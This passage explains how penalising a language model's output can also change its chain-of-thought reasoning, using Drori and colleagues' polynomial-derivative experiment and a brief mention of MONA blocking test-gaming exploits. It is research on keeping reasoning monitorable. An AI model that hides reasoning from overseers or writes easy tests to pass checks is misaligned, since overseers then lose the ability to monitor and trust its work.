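The first term adjusts the reasoning directly, making it less likely if penalised outputs follow it more often than average and more likely if they follow it less often. This is the ordinary effect of reward on earlier tokens through the later tokens they lead to. Suppose half of all reasoning contains a certain expression, which then appears in the output 80% of the time, compared with 20% after other reasoning. With a penalty of 1, the average penalty is 0.5, so the average advantage is −0.3 for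 reasoning with the expression and +0.3 for reasoning without it. Training therefore makes the expression rarer in the reasoning, even though the penalty applies only to the output.

The second term is meant to adjust only the output, but the same parameters $\theta$ produce the reasoning, so changing them to adjust the output can also change the reasoning. In the simplest case, a single parameter would control how often the policy writes the expression in both. If that rate starts at 50% and training lowers the expression's log-odds in the output by 1, the rate falls to 27% in both. A real network has billions of parameters and can partly separate the two, so the effect on the reasoning would normally be weaker.

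To block the first route, the researchers deleted the first term, so the penalty no longer trained the reasoning, while the reward for solving the task still did. To block the second, they used one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output. Both changes were needed, because the first term would still train a separate reasoning model to avoid whatever led to penalties, and a single model would still use the same parameters for the reasoning and the output.

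### The polynomial task

In one of their experiments, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to find the derivative of a polynomial of degree 4 to 8 and write it in factored form. As a smaller example, the derivative of $(x-1)^2(x+2)$ is $3x^2 - 3$ in full and $3(x-1)(x+1)$ when factored. A model can write out the full form and then factor it, or use the product rule to reach the factors without writing the full form. The prompt included worked examples of the second approach, but the untrained model did not follow them.

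Drori and colleagues then trained the model with a reward for solving the task and a penalty if a simple text match found the fully expanded derivative in the output. Averaged over ten runs, the expanded derivative disappeared from the reasoning as well. When the researchers blocked both routes, most of it came back, and the training reward stayed the same.

The policy earned as much with the expanded form of the derivative in its reasoning as without it, so the expanded form probably disappeared because of the penalty on the output. If writing it out had made the answers worse, training on the task reward could have removed it without any penalty. The result with both blocks in place doesn't show how much of the change came through each route.

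Despite their paper's title, the researchers accept that this task is not an example of concealment. The text match checked for the expanded derivative itself, and the policy had stopped writing it and now worked out the answer in a different way.

The experiment also covers the reasoning as a whole, which can be long. The reasoning comes before the output, so a reward based on later text did change earlier text. But the researchers did not report whether the change reached the first sentence of the reasoning or only the point where the model would have written out the derivative.

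### Openings that change without credit

Because the same parameters produce every part of a response, the opening can change even when it receives no credit. For example, training that makes the body of a response more confident might also make the first sentence more confident, even if that sentence did not help earn any reward. After training with correctness rewards, models stated near-certainty on unfamiliar questions, which may be an example of this effect, since no reward had applied to the confidence score.

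Under MONA, later rewards can affect earlier steps through shared parameters, because one network writes all the steps. In its experiments, blocking the credit still prevented the exploits. This is probably because shared parameters spread habits that suit both earlier and later steps, such as using or avoiding the same expression, but practice at writing programs doesn't particularly encourage a policy to write easy tests that a later program can pass.

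In the polynomial task, the penalised expression was the same in the output and in the reasoning, which should make this kind of spread easier. It is unknown whether the tone of a later paragraph spreads to an opening in the same way. Researchers could test this by training a policy on complete responses while removing the opening tokens' terms from the gradient. If the openings still changed as much as in ordinary training, shared parameters could account for the change. If the openings did not change, their change in ordinary training would have come from credit for what followed or for how the judge scored the openings themselves.
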